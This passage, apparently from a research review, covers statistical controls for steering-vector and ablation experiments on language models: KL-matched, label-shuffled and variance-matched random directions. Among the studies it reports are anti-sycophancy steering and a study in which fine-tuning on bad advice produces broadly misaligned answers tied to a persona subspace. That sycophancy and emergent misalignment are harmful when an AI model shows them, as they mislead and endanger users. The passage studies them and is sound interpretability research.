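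Matching κ removes this advantage. Solving the formula for c and substituting the result into the linear formula for the score gives

Δs ≈ √(2κ) (v·g) / √(vᵀFv)

so at a fixed κ, directions differ only in how much they move the behaviour for a given disturbance of the output. The stricter match changed some of Raj's results. Of 109 combinations of model, behaviour, layer and coefficient, the target exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its 20 controls in 105 when the controls had equal length, and in 92 when they had equal KL divergence.

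The choice of null family still matters after matching KL. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, at equal KL, the top 5% of effects were above 3.84 for principal-component directions and above 2.35 for isotropic ones. Matching KL also makes the controls longer than the target, which may push activations further outside their normal range, where effects unrelated to any concept become more likely. Running both versions takes twice as much compute, but it shows whether the target's rank depends on the definition of strength.

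### Calibrating controls without looking at the behaviour

The KL divergence has to be measured on prompts unrelated to the behaviour. On the behaviour's own prompts, the intended change would count as strength, and the controls would have to cause an equally large change of some other kind to match it. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) uses a KL limit to set its steering coefficient. The procedure for a set of controls is as follows.

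1. Fix the target, its layer and its coefficient, using data that will not appear in the final test.
2. Choose the unrelated prompts. Raj takes eight from each of the six other behaviours, 48 in all. Luo and colleagues use a separate set of neutral prompts, 256 of them in their later studies.
3. Measure the target's average KL divergence on those prompts, at the same token positions that will serve for the controls. Raj uses the one position where the model chooses its answer, while Luo and colleagues average over 16 tokens.
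4. Draw a control and try a coefficient c₀. If the resulting divergence is κ₀ and the goal is κ*, the next guess is c₀√(κ*/κ₀), since KL grows roughly with the square of the coefficient.
5. Once one coefficient gives too little divergence and another too much, keep halving the interval between them until the divergence is close enough. Both studies accept a deviation of 10%, which corresponds to about 5% in the coefficient.
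6. Save every control and its coefficient, and only then run the behaviour test, once for each direction.

The search should aim for the middle of the accepted range. A search that raises the coefficient from zero and stops at the first acceptable value would leave every control near the bottom of the range, slightly weaker than the target.

Behaviour scores must not influence any of these steps. A researcher who sees that a control raises sycophancy could redraw it or choose a lower coefficient that also looks reasonable, which would make the target look stronger by comparison. Tuning each control for the largest behavioural effect would bias the comparison against the target if the target's coefficient were chosen by a different rule. Luo and colleagues guard against both biases by choosing coefficients from the neutral prompts alone and recording a digital fingerprint of each direction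 before they see any test output.

Some controls won't reach the required divergence. Raj matched 94.7% of them overall but only 82.0% in Mistral, which leaves about four unmatched out of every 20. Dropping them could favour the target if the hard-to-match directions also have unusual effects. The cautious rule counts each unmatched control as an exceedance, meaning a control whose effect is at least as large as the target's. With four such controls out of 20, the p-value would be at least 5/21, or about 0.24. Drawing replacements loses less statistical power, provided the researcher fixes the replacement rule in advance and reports how many draws failed.

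A match on one set of prompts may not hold on another. Shafran and Geva found that the sensitive directions change with the context, so two vectors with equal KL divergence on encyclopedia text could have different divergences on multiple-choice questions. Raj's calibration prompts reduce this risk because they have the same format as the test questions and differ only in the behaviour they concern. Measuring the divergence again on a second set of unrelated prompts would show how well the match holds.

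The match also holds only at the steering strength where the researcher made it. Luo and colleagues found that the divergence grew with the square of the coefficient, but the behavioural effect did not keep up with the square root of the divergence. Researchers who report results at several strengths therefore have to run the controls at each one, instead of scaling up the control effects measured at a single strength.

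### Checking the size of the edit

When an intervention removes or replaces a component instead of adding a vector, directions of equal length can produce edits of different sizes. In the earlier example, ablating (0.6, 0.8) changed the activation (2, 1) by 2 units. Ablating (0.8, −0.6), which also has length one, would change it by 1 unit.

Eftekharizadeh measured this in a study of whether a model explaining its answer uses the hint that led to that answer. The target directions encoded which option the hint had named. Removing a direction v from an activation h makes an edit of size |h·v|. The study also replaced the component of h along v with that of h′, the activation under a different hint, which makes an edit of size |(h′ − h)·v|. All the directions had length one, yet in Llama 3.2 3B the covariance-matched controls removed about 1.9 times as much as the target.

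In Llama 3.2 1B, the imbalance was reversed. When the study swapped components, the covariance-matched controls made edits only about 8% as large as the target's. This is expected, because the target was fitted to the difference between hints, and a random direction contains little of that difference. This was also the study's only comparison in which the target met the criterion for a specific effect. An edit twelve times as large could produce a larger effect whatever the direction encodes, so Eftekharizadeh reports the imbalance alongside the pass and does not treat the pass as clean evidence of a specific effect.

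Measuring the size of the edits takes a few dot products on stored activations, and a study can report the ratio of control to target edit size for each null family. For swaps, a researcher could also scale the controls' edits up to the target's average size. This scaling doesn't work for removal, because an edit can't remove more of a component than the activation contains.

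## Building label-shuffled directions

Label-shuffled directions test what the labels contribute, because they keep the target's examples and fitting procedure and reassign only the labels.

Building each control direction takes four steps when the examples are unpaired, like the 72 texts with a concept and 72 without it that Wu and colleagues used.

1. Take the stored activations of all the examples at the target's layer.
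2. Shuffle the labels, so that 72 examples still count as positive, but a different 72.
3. Refit the direction. A difference of means takes one subtraction, while a probe needs training again.
4. Match the new direction's strength to the target's and run the behaviour test.

With pairs, a free shuffle would put both members of some pairs on the same side, and the topic differences that the pairing had cancelled would come back. So the researcher tosses a coin for each pair and, on tails, swaps its two labels. The swap only changes the sign of the pair's difference, dᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻, so the control is

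v = (1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢ, where each εᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability

The refit has to repeat every decision that depended on the labels. For example, if the researcher dropped the examples that a first fit misclassified, or took a principal component and pointed it towards the positive class, each shuffle needs the same step with its own labels. Otherwise the target direction keeps an unfair advantage.

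### What the shuffle assumes

The target's rank among label-shuffled directions gives a valid p-value if, under the null hypothesis, the shuffled data are as likely as the real data. For unpaired examples, this means that every assignment of the labels with the same class sizes is equally likely, given the activations. For pairs, the differences must keep the same joint distribution when any of them change sign:

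(d₁, …, dₙ) has the same distribution as (ε₁d₁, …, εₙdₙ), for every pattern of signs

Hemerik and Goeman (2018), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, prove that the false-alarm rate then stays at or below the chosen level, even with a random sample of shuffles. The proof requires that the original labelling count as one of the shuffles and that the full set of possible shuffles form a group, meaning that any two shuffles done in succession equal another in the set, and that each can be undone by one in the set. Sign flips and permutations each form a group. A set restricted to balanced flips, which reverse exactly half of the pairs, fails both requirements because it excludes the original labelling, which reverses none. Hemerik and Goeman warn that balanced permutations produce too many false alarms.

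The condition for pairs rules out any consistent difference between the two members, whether or not it has to do with the concept. Suppose each difference is

dᵢ = c + w + rᵢ

where c comes from the concept, w from wording that always goes with the positive member, and rᵢ from everything else. Averaging keeps c and w, while random flips mostly cancel both. If w alone moves the behaviour, the target will still beat its shuffled versions, and the researcher may credit the concept.

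The anti-sycophancy pairs that Luo and colleagues used have this problem. The positive answer always begins with "No" and the negative one with "Yes", so their test can't separate resistance to flattery from a preference for the word "No". The part of a direction due to wording can be small and still have a large effect. When Gao and colleagues tied each answer letter to one meaning, they isolated the part of the direction that most affects the model's choice between letters. That part held 15.4% of the direction's squared length but kept 96.3% of the effect that followed the letters.

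Randomising the letter or word separately for each pair restores the symmetry. Some of w will remain in the target, but on average the same amount will remain in the shuffled directions. If the researcher has balanced the letters exactly, flipping pairs independently would spoil that balance in the controls. One way to avoid this is to match each pair whose positive answer is A with a pair whose positive answer is B, and flip the two together. These joint flips still form a group, and the letters still cancel in every control.

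Related pairs also need to flip together. If three pairs are paraphrases of one question, their differences will tend to point the same way even when the labels mean nothing. Flipping them independently would destroy that agreement in the controls but not in the target. Neuroscientists face a similar problem when testing whether brain recordings follow speech. In *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking*, Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues (2026) argue that each way of randomising such data implies a different null hypothesis, and that a good method preserves how each signal varies over time. They recommend comparing the recording with a mismatched stretch of speech instead of shuffling individual time points.

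With unpaired data, the most common confound is a difference in source. If the texts with the concept come from forums and those without it come from an encyclopedia, the target direction will include the difference between forums and encyclopedias. Shuffling labels within each source helps only if each source has examples of both classes.

### How many shuffles the data allow

With n pairs there are 2ⁿ patterns of signs, including the original labelling. Five pairs give 32 patterns, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/32, or about 0.03. Reaching the 5% level takes at least five pairs, the 1% level takes seven, and the 0.1% level takes ten. If related pairs are flipped together, n is the number of groups.

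Drawing more shuffles doesn't remove the limit. A thousand random flips of five pairs would repeat each pattern about 31 times, including the target's own. Each repeat of the target's pattern would count as an exceedance. With so few pairs, it is better to list all 32 patterns and test each one once.

For ablation, the smallest possible p-value is twice as high. Reversing every pair turns v into −v, and removing −v from an activation is the same operation as removing v. The fully reversed pattern therefore always ties with the target, so with five pairs the p-value can't be lower than 2/32.

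Labels on unpaired examples can be shuffled in more ways. Five positive and five negative examples have 252 possible labellings, and Wu and colleagues' 144 texts have far more than anyone could test.

### Why shuffled directions resemble the target

Shuffling might seem to produce directions unrelated to the target, but with paired data it often doesn't. Luo and colleagues derive how close they stay. Let u be the target scaled to length one, so that dᵢ·u is the part of pair i's difference that lies along the target. The part of a shuffled mean along u is

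(1/n) Σ εᵢ(dᵢ·u)

Its mean is zero, because each sign is as likely to be plus as minus. Its variance is (1/n²) Σ (dᵢ·u)², so its standard deviation is rms(dᵢ·u)/√n, where rms is the root mean square.

The length of the shuffled mean follows in the same way. When we expand its square, the products of different pairs average to zero, leaving (1/n²) Σ ‖dᵢ‖². The typical length is therefore rms(‖dᵢ‖)/√n. The cosine with the target is the part along u divided by the length, and √n cancels:

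sd(cos) ≈ A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

A² is the share of the pairs' total squared length that lies along the target. Adding more pairs of the same kind doesn't shrink A, because it shortens the shuffled mean and its component along the target by the same factor. For isotropic directions, the value corresponding to A is only 1/√d.

The formula is approximate and is most accurate when the shuffled means all have similar lengths. For their main vector, Luo and colleagues calculated an A of 0.606 and measured a standard deviation of 0.577. They also simulated 4,000 shuffles for each of 21 combinations of dataset, Qwen model and layer. The measured standard deviations ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, and A differed from them by 0.075 on average. In Qwen3-14B, A for the anti-sycophancy pairs ranged from 0.42 to 0.98 across layers, so how much the controls can differ from the target depends largely on the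 layer.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses the average cosine between each pair's difference and the steering vector to describe how well one vector represents all the pairs. A is closely related to this average. If the differences all have the same length, A is the root mean square of the cosines, so it can't be smaller than their average. So when the pairs agree more closely, a single vector represents them better, but its shuffled versions also resemble it more.

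Unpaired shuffles usually have less of this problem. A difference of means with shuffled labels is a sum of activations with random weights, so with many examples it behaves almost like a covariance-matched direction drawn from those examples. Its resemblance to the target therefore depends on the share of the examples' variance that lies along the target, which tends to be small when the texts differ widely in topic. Pairing removes the variation in topic from the differences, so a larger share of the remaining variance lies along the target.

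### What scaling up a short mean does

Before scaling, a shuffled mean is usually much shorter than the target because its terms partly cancel. With 100 pairs and an A of 0.6, the target can be up to six times as long as a typical shuffled mean. Researchers then lengthen the shuffled mean until it matches the target in length or in KL divergence.

If 100 pairs all have the same difference, a typical shuffle might keep 55 of the differences and reverse 45. Their mean would point in the same direction as the target but be a tenth as long, so scaling it up tenfold would reproduce the target. A shuffle that keeps 45 and reverses 55 would give the exact opposite of the target after the same scaling. About half of the controls would therefore tie with the target, giving a p-value of about 0.5 even though the labels are perfectly consistent.

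If the researcher left all the vectors at their natural lengths, the same target would easily rank first. Both tests are valid under exchangeability because each treats the target and the controls alike. At natural length, the target can rank first because its examples are consistent, which makes its vector long and the steering strong, whereas at equal strength only its orientation matters. A researcher who runs both tests can see whether a failure at equal strength comes from discarding the difference in length.

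*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) encountered a similar problem when looking for the feature whose average activation differed most between two conditions. Dividing each difference by the feature's standard deviation gave larger results with random labels than with the real ones, because with random labels the divisor was mostly noise. The study therefore used the raw difference. The largest difference with the real labels was 31.55. Over 200 shuffles, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55.

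Shuffled directions point partly towards the target as often as partly away from it, so their average effect can be close to zero even if many of them have large effects. Raj drew 20 shuffles at each of 109 operating points (combinations of model, behaviour, layer and coefficient). The shuffles had an average effect of 0.001, compared with 0.124 for the targets. However, the target's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its shuffles at only 79 of the 109 points, including 17 of the 32 in Llama 3.1. It exceeded the same percentile of isotropic directions of equal length at 105 points. The 109 points come from only 28 vectors, so they are not independent, but the difference between 79 and 105 shows why a study should report the spread of its controls or the target's rank among them, as well as their mean.

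### Shuffling an anti-sycophancy vector 320 times

Luo and colleagues ran the most detailed test of a target direction against its own label shuffles. They added their anti-sycophancy vector at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B, which moved the model's preference between two answers by an average of 4.232 logits across 128 items. Their first screen used too few draws, so they then tested 320 directions from each of three null families, all at the same KL divergence as the target.

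| Null family | Exceedances out of 320 | p-value after Holm correction | Standard deviation of cosine with the target | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Top eight principal components | 0 | 0.009 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Label-shuffled | 4 | 0.016 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The target direction therefore failed the preset 1% threshold only against directions built from its own shuffled labels. The four shuffled directions that exceeded the target's effect had cosines of 0.93, 0.87, 0.86 and 0.80 with it. Among the shuffled directions, the rank correlation between cosine with the target and effect was 0.94.

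Luo and colleagues pooled all 960 controls and grouped them by cosine to see how the effect depends on direction. They chose this analysis after seeing the main results, and the families differ in more than cosine, so the figures are descriptive.

| Average cosine with the target | Average effect | Share of the target's effect |
|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | −3.40 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 1.23 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 3.07 | 73% |
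| 0.49 | 3.60 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 4.13 | 97% |
| 1.00 (the target) | 4.23 | 100% |

A direction with a cosine of 0.30 has only 9% of its squared length along the target, yet such directions had 73% of the target's effect. The effect clearly depends on direction, since the reverse of the target moved the score by −3.90. But a wide range of directions worked nearly as well as the target, which makes it hard to argue that this vector is special.

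The study also required the target to do well on the items where it worked worst. This was measured by the seventh-lowest of the 128 item effects, roughly the 5th percentile, for the target and each control. The target's value was −1.5, so it pushed the model the wrong way by at least 1.5 on seven items. It failed against all three families, with corrected p-values of 0.97, 0.87 and 0.79. The isotropic p-value is 0.97 even without the correction, because about 310 of the 320 isotropic directions did at least as well as the target. A direction with little effect on the behaviour has little chance to do harm, so the requirement is hard for any strong vector to meet. The authors didn't know how often a real concept vector would pass, and they treat the result as a failure to establish the claim, not as evidence that the effect is absent.

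Luo and colleagues then fitted new vectors to a second dataset that balanced the position of the answers, the truth of the statements and the prompt templates. Against label-shuffled directions, the uncorrected p-value was 0.18 in Qwen and 0.79 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The first vector's fixed "No" and "Yes" may partly explain its better result, but too much else changed between the datasets to be sure. Exchangeability was doubtful even in the balanced dataset, because the geometry of the pairs varied with the truth of the statement or the template in 19 of 30 checks.

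Another test used facts about which the simulated user was either right or wrong. In both models and with both scoring methods, steering made the model favour the correct answer more when the user was wrong. In three of the four cases, steering also made the model favour the correct answer less when the user was right, so the vector seems to have encouraged disagreement in general. Label shuffling couldn't have revealed this, because swapping the labels reverses both correction and general disagreement. When three people rated free-form answers, steering raised DeepSeek's rate of stating the correct fact to a mistaken user by 17 percentage points, with no significant loss when the user was right. Qwen's rate rose by less than 2 points.

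### Vectors that passed

To check that a vector could pass the test, Luo and colleagues later ran positive controls, which are vectors that should pass. One makes the model continue English text in French. They compared it with a vector for reducing toxic language, which they expected to give a weaker result. They tested each vector in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 512 items, against 999 directions per family. To pass, a vector had to meet the 1% threshold both on average and on its worst items. The French vector passed in both models, but the toxicity vector passed only in DeepSeek.

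The label-shuffled controls in this study were of a different kind, though. In every block of 16 pairs, the authors reversed exactly eight. The signs then add up to zero, so whatever all the pairs have in common cancels exactly:

Σ εᵢdᵢ = Σ εᵢ(dᵢ − d̄), where d̄ is the mean difference

Controls built with independent flips keep part of d̄, which scaling then magnifies. Balanced controls contain only the pairs' deviations from d̄, so they probably resemble the target less and are easier to beat. They are also the kind of restricted set that Hemerik and Goeman warn about, because they exclude the original labelling. The passes show that a vector with a strong effect can meet the 1% threshold against balanced controls, but they don't show that it would have met the threshold against independent flips.

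None of the three passes survived a check on the assumption of exchangeability. The check tests whether a result would hold in the worst case if the orientation of each pair were slightly biased. Its parameter, Γ, was 1.10, which by the usual definition means that the odds of a pair pointing one way can be as high as 1.1 to 1, a probability of 52.4% instead of 50%. Such a small bias matters because it accumulates over pairs. With 500 pairs, it would shift the expected sum of the signs by about 24, while the standard deviation from chance alone is about 22. The check doesn't show that such a bias existed, but a faint regularity in how the pairs were written could create one.

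### Scrambled hints in the self-explanation study

Eftekharizadeh also used label shuffling in the ablations that tested whether a model draws on the hint that influenced its answer when explaining that answer. The hint was a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. It raised the rate at which the three main models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points.

To find how the model represents the hint, the study compared activations when the hint named one wrong option with activations when it named another, and took the difference. It used many such differences to estimate a vector for each option. For each held-out question, it used the difference between two of these vectors as the target. It removed the target from the activation where the model gives its answer and measured the change in the first word of the explanation. It scaled this change so that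 1 equals the change from rewriting the hint to name the other option.

In Llama 3.2 3B, removing the target had a small effect of 0.0028, but its confidence interval excluded zero, and it was larger than the effect of removing the covariance-matched direction with all three random seeds. For the second null family, the study assigned random options to the hints in each training question, refitted the option vectors and removed the resulting directions. These had effects of 0.0017 to 0.0022, or 61% to 76% of the target's. The target therefore failed the study's test, which had required the upper confidence limit of this share to be below 50%. The shuffled edits were about as large as the target's, so edit size doesn't explain the result.

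The study used three shuffles per model, with seeds 0, 1 and 2. Each seed required five refits, because the directions for each fifth of the questions were fitted on the other four fifths, but the five refits together produce one average effect. The target beat all three shuffles, but three shuffles can't give a p-value below 0.25, so the judgment that the target failed this control is based on the size of the shuffled effects, not on rank. In two of the three comparisons, the confidence interval for the target's advantage excluded zero. The labels may therefore have contributed something, though less than the comparison with covariance-matched directions suggested.

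The shuffled directions may have done so well because they resemble the target, since they are built from the same activation differences. Some lean towards the target and others lean away from it. When a study steers with them, the effects of these two groups tend to cancel in the average. In an ablation, removing either kind deletes the same component, so both reproduce part of the target's effect.

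The scramble also changed the structure of the data, because the study drew new options for each question separately. The shuffled data had about 181 distinct combinations of options, compared with about 50 in the real data. Eftekharizadeh therefore calls the comparison a stress test and doesn't claim that it isolates the identity of the hint. Renaming the options once for the whole training set would have kept the structure, but the controls would then have been real hint directions for the wrong options, which is a different comparison.

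### Two readings of a failure

When label-shuffled directions match the target direction's effect, the labels may have contributed nothing, or the shuffled directions may have been so similar to the target that they produced the same effect. The test doesn't support the concept claim in either case, but the first explanation is evidence against the claim, while the second means a better test is needed.

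The p-value doesn't distinguish the two readings, but the cosines can help. If shuffled directions nearly perpendicular to the target have effects as large as the target's, its orientation doesn't matter much and the first reading is more likely. The second is more likely if only directions close to the target match its effect. For the vector of Luo and colleagues, all four exceedances had cosines of at least 0.80, while controls with cosines near zero had less than a third of the target's effect, so those exceedances don't show that the labels did nothing. The cosines of the scrambled directions in the self-explanation study would allow the same check, and computing them requires only stored activations.

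A researcher can calculate A before running any steered model. If it is close to 1, nearly every shuffle will be a near copy of the target or of its reverse, and the researcher would learn little from a failure, however many shuffles the study draws. Fixed wording can raise A because it adds the same component to every difference. In that case, varying the words and letters across pairs may lower A, and it also makes the exchangeability assumption more plausible. A lower steering strength may also help by widening the gap between the shuffles' effects and the target's. At the strength that Luo and colleagues used, directions with a cosine of 0.90 had 97% of the target's effect, whereas a proportional response would have given them 90%. However, the effects would be smaller at a lower strength, so the test would need more prompts to measure them.

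If a study discards the shuffles whose directions resemble the target, its p-value is no longer guaranteed to be valid. The target has a cosine of 1 with itself, so a rule that excludes high cosines would also exclude the original labelling. The study can still plot the effects of the less similar shuffles separately, as long as it computes the p-value from all the shuffles.

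## Choosing controls for an ablation claim

Ablating a direction removes only what the activations already contain along it, so ablating the target direction may do more damage than ablating the controls simply because it changes the activations more.

### Why removing an isotropic direction is usually harmless

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations at one layer. The variance along a direction v of length one is vᵀΣv, and the total variance is tr(Σ), the sum of the diagonal entries. For an isotropic direction, each squared coordinate averages 1/d and the products of different coordinates average zero, so

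E[vᵀΣv] = tr(Σ)/d

Removing an isotropic random direction from a d-dimensional space removes 1/d of the variance on average, or 0.024% in 4,096 dimensions. Zhao (2025), in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, fitted a direction in each of five models to track the state of mind a sentence expresses, from despair to calm, and compared it with 500 random directions. The random directions accounted for between 0.049% and 0.259% of the variance on average, depending on the model, which matches 1/d for 2,048 and 384 dimensions. The fitted directions accounted for between 1.63% and 4.82%, each more than any of the random directions in its model.

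A difference of that size can produce a significant result by itself. Suppose the activations have 4,096 dimensions and a total variance of 4,096, so an isotropic direction carries 1 unit on average. The target carries 2% of the variance, or about 82 units. Suppose ablation lowers accuracy by 0.05 percentage points per unit removed, whatever the direction encodes. Removing an isotropic direction then lowers accuracy by about 0.05 points, and removing the target lowers it by 4.1. The target ranks first against 99 controls, for a p-value of 0.01, but removing any other direction with 82 units would have lowered accuracy just as much.

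Drawing more isotropic directions wouldn't help, because practically none of them would carry 82 units. Even if all the variance lay along a single line, only 2% of isotropic directions would carry more than 5.4 times the average. The effects of such controls can also vary too little for standardised comparisons to be useful. In eight of the 472 comparisons in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, the effects of the ten random ablations showed no measurable variation, so the target's distance from them in standard deviations was infinite.

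A control that barely affects the behaviour under study may still change the output text. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed one random direction at all 80 layers of a model and tested it on two sets of 50 answers. The behaviour appeared in 19 and 23 answers, compared with 21 and 23 without ablation, but the text changed in 42 and 44. These changes confirm that the ablation code ran, but they don't show that the control was as strong as the target, because a tiny edit can change a whole text by switching the model's choice between two almost equally likely tokens.

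### Matching the number of dimensions

If the target is a subspace, the controls should at least remove the same number of dimensions. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used an early version of this control to test whether BERT, a model that predicts words from their context, relies on grammatical information. They trained linear classifiers to predict a property such as part of speech, removed the classifiers' directions from the activations, and repeated this until a new classifier did little better than always guessing the most common label, a procedure called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

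| Property | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removing the property's directions | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Starts of phrases | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A larger drop for the target means that the number of dimensions removed doesn't explain the damage. When the random removal did as much harm, Elazar and colleagues concluded they had no evidence that the model uses the property. The comparison is most informative in the middle rows. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 leaves only 30 in either version. In a second experiment on masked words, the count for grammatical relations reached 820, and accuracy fell to 4.67% with either removal.

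Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test for the first three properties. For two of them, removing random directions did more damage than removing the directions INLP found. For grammatical relations, accuracy fell to 8.7% with INLP's 779 directions and to 4.67% with 779 random ones. The random directions span all 768 dimensions, so the control removed the whole representation, while INLP evidently left part of it intact. Some of INLP's directions must therefore have been redundant, so a control should match the number of independent dimensions removed, not the number of classifier directions.

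Removing fewer directions gave clearer results. Mean projection removes one direction per class, from the mean of all the other classes to the mean of that class. For fine-grained part of speech, it removed 45 directions instead of 765. Word accuracy fell to 65.4%, compared with 93.9% after removing 45 random directions.

When an ablation removes very few dimensions, the control is too easy to beat, and a null result for the target is hard to interpret. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using a dataset whose answers depend on exactly two features. In one model with 79.8% accuracy, removing either feature changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Even removing the directions for the correct answer lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points, compared with 16.5 in a similar model.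 Removing a few random directions had no effect either. The lack of a drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model ignores a feature.

Rozanova and colleagues also tried the reverse intervention, which keeps only the selected directions and removes everything else. Keeping as few as three random dimensions could either preserve the original accuracy or greatly reduce it, so they warn that a single random baseline can mislead.

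### Matching the layer and the operation

The controls also need to use the same layers, token positions and type of edit as the target. Otherwise, a larger drop for the target could come from a difference in where or how the researcher intervened.

The effect of removing a direction can depend heavily on the layer. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) tested models on tasks that require tracking a running quantity, such as the nesting depth of brackets. On the bracket task, removing the probe's direction at layer 19 of Mamba-130M, a model that carries a running state from token to token, eliminated 46% of its accuracy above chance. Doing the same at layer 23, where the probe was most accurate, eliminated only 0.7%. Controls from one of these layers would be a poor comparison for a target from the other.

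Jiang also found that a researcher can unknowingly fit a probe to one quantity and ablate another. A Mamba block returns its own output separately from the running total that came before it. If a researcher fits the probe to that earlier total but ablates the sum of the total and the block's output, the probed and ablated quantities differ by 31% in relative size in the middle layers and by over 90% at the ends.

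The value that replaces the removed component matters too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a model's components, and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation, which substitutes an average activation. For a direction v, setting the component to zero makes an edit with a mean square of

E[(h·v)²] = Var(h·v) + (h̄·v)²

where h̄ is the mean activation. Setting it to its mean leaves only the first term. If the component has a mean of 5 and a variance of 4, the mean squared edit is 29 with zero ablation and 4 with mean ablation. A target set to zero would have an unfair advantage over a control set to its mean.

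### Matching the variance removed

If removing the target causes a larger drop in performance than removing a control with the same variance, the damage depends on which component is removed, not just on how much variance is lost. The target's concept label could still be wrong. Zhao's shuffled-label control doesn't settle whether the label is right. Removing a shuffled direction left the accuracy of score predictions almost unchanged, but that may be because the shuffled directions carried much less variance than the target.

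Jiang built matched controls by drawing 10,000 random directions and keeping the 200 whose variance was closest to the probe direction's, within 20% if enough qualified. The tests covered a Transformer and a Mamba model on two tasks, bracket depth and parity (whether a string has contained an odd or even number of ones so far). In all four combinations, removing the probe direction did more damage than removing any of the 200 controls, so each p-value was at most 1/201, or about 0.005. A separate comparison used 500 unmatched random directions, which allow a p-value no lower than 1/501, or about 0.002. After a Holm correction for all eight tests, every p-value was at most 0.02.

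But the match may have been much looser than 20%. Jiang reports that most probe directions carried tens of times the variance of a random one. If the 10,000 candidates were isotropic, at most about 200 would have carried more than 5.4 times the average, so the band would have had to widen far beyond 20%. The controls' average effects were at most 0.0034%, which is also what one would expect from low-variance directions. The size of the target's effect is uncertain too, because the paper gives drops of 19% and 32% on parity in one place and at most 4.9% in another.

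Constructing the controls is more reliable than searching for them. Draw one random direction a inside the top principal components, as Luo and colleagues do, and another, b, among the remaining components. Then combine them:

v = a cos θ + b sin θ

Different principal components are uncorrelated, so the variance along v is s_a cos²θ + s_b sin²θ, where s_a and s_b are the variances along a and b. To reach the target's variance s*, set

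cos²θ = (s* − s_b)/(s_a − s_b)

With s* = 82, s_a = 400 and s_b = 0.5, cos²θ is 0.204. Every draw of a and b with s_b < s* < s_a gives a new control with exactly the right variance. If the ablation sets the component to zero, the match should also account for the mean. The researcher can do this by using the average of hhᵀ instead of the covariance matrix, both to find the components and to measure along them.

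*DecodeShare* (2026) also describes choosing or scaling the controls so that their average squared edit matches the target's, with both measured on activations from the position where the ablation acts. Scaling a control up doesn't work for removal, but the researcher can instead remove only a fraction α of the target's component, which multiplies its squared edit by α². Matching a target with an average squared edit of 82 to a control with an average of 1 would require an α of about 0.11. An ablation that weak no longer tests what happens when the whole component is removed.

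Studies that remove sparse autoencoder features can match their controls in a similar way. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) builds a control set by adding random features one at a time until their combined contribution to the activation is about the same length as the target's. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) matches features by how often and how strongly they are active. Removing 26 features associated with self-correction lowered the rate at which a steered model corrected itself from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing matched random features raised it to 4.2%. The study used only three random sets, so the lowest possible p-value is again 0.25.

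### The random subspace in the persona study

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* compares a large effect with a control that matches some of these properties but not others. Fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one field can make it give harmful answers on unrelated topics. The extracted subspace has up to four dimensions and separates a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Removing it at three layers throughout fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same rank, at the same layers and in the same way, gave a share of 27.5%.

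The study used the same random subspace for all three training seeds, so its control is, in the paper's words, "one draw from the null distribution replicated across training seeds". With one control, the rank-based p-value is 0.5.

More draws of the same kind wouldn't add much, because random subspaces also don't match the persona subspace in how much variance their ablation removes. The model has 5,120 dimensions, so a random four-dimensional subspace carries about 0.08% of the variance on average, while the paper states that the persona subspace carries a much larger share. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of removing this particular subspace from the effect of removing any subspace the model measurably uses. The paper says a usage-matched control is the missing test. The style and topic subspaces that the study built with the same method would be good candidates.

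Fine-tuning without the subspace also reduced the narrow behaviour that the training data taught from 90.2% to 0.0%. This measure depends on the same alignment scores as the main result, so it can't show whether the ablation removed a specific tendency towards misalignment or a broader ability to play a bad character.

### When the information survives the ablation

Even with a perfectly matched control, the ablation may not have removed the information. To check this, Jiang trained a new probe on the ablated activations. For a Transformer on the bracket task, the new probe and the original were both 100% accurate. For Mamba on parity, probe accuracy was 98.7% before the ablation and 98.8% after it. The new probe's accuracy was within 2 percentage points of the original's in 58 of 60 combinations of task, model and training seed.

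Jiang explains this with a two-coordinate example. Suppose an activation stores a yes-or-no variable y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first coordinate. Ablating that coordinate leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate without loss. The model's accuracy collapses if the later layers also read the first coordinate, but stays the same if they read the second.

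In the first case, ablating the target could easily cause a larger drop than ablating any of the 500 random directions, for a p-value of 0.002. That would be good evidence that the model depends on the first coordinate, but y is still available in the second coordinate. So a significant drop shows only that the model is sensitive to losing this copy of y, not that it needs y. In the second case, the lack of a drop doesn't show that the model ignores y.

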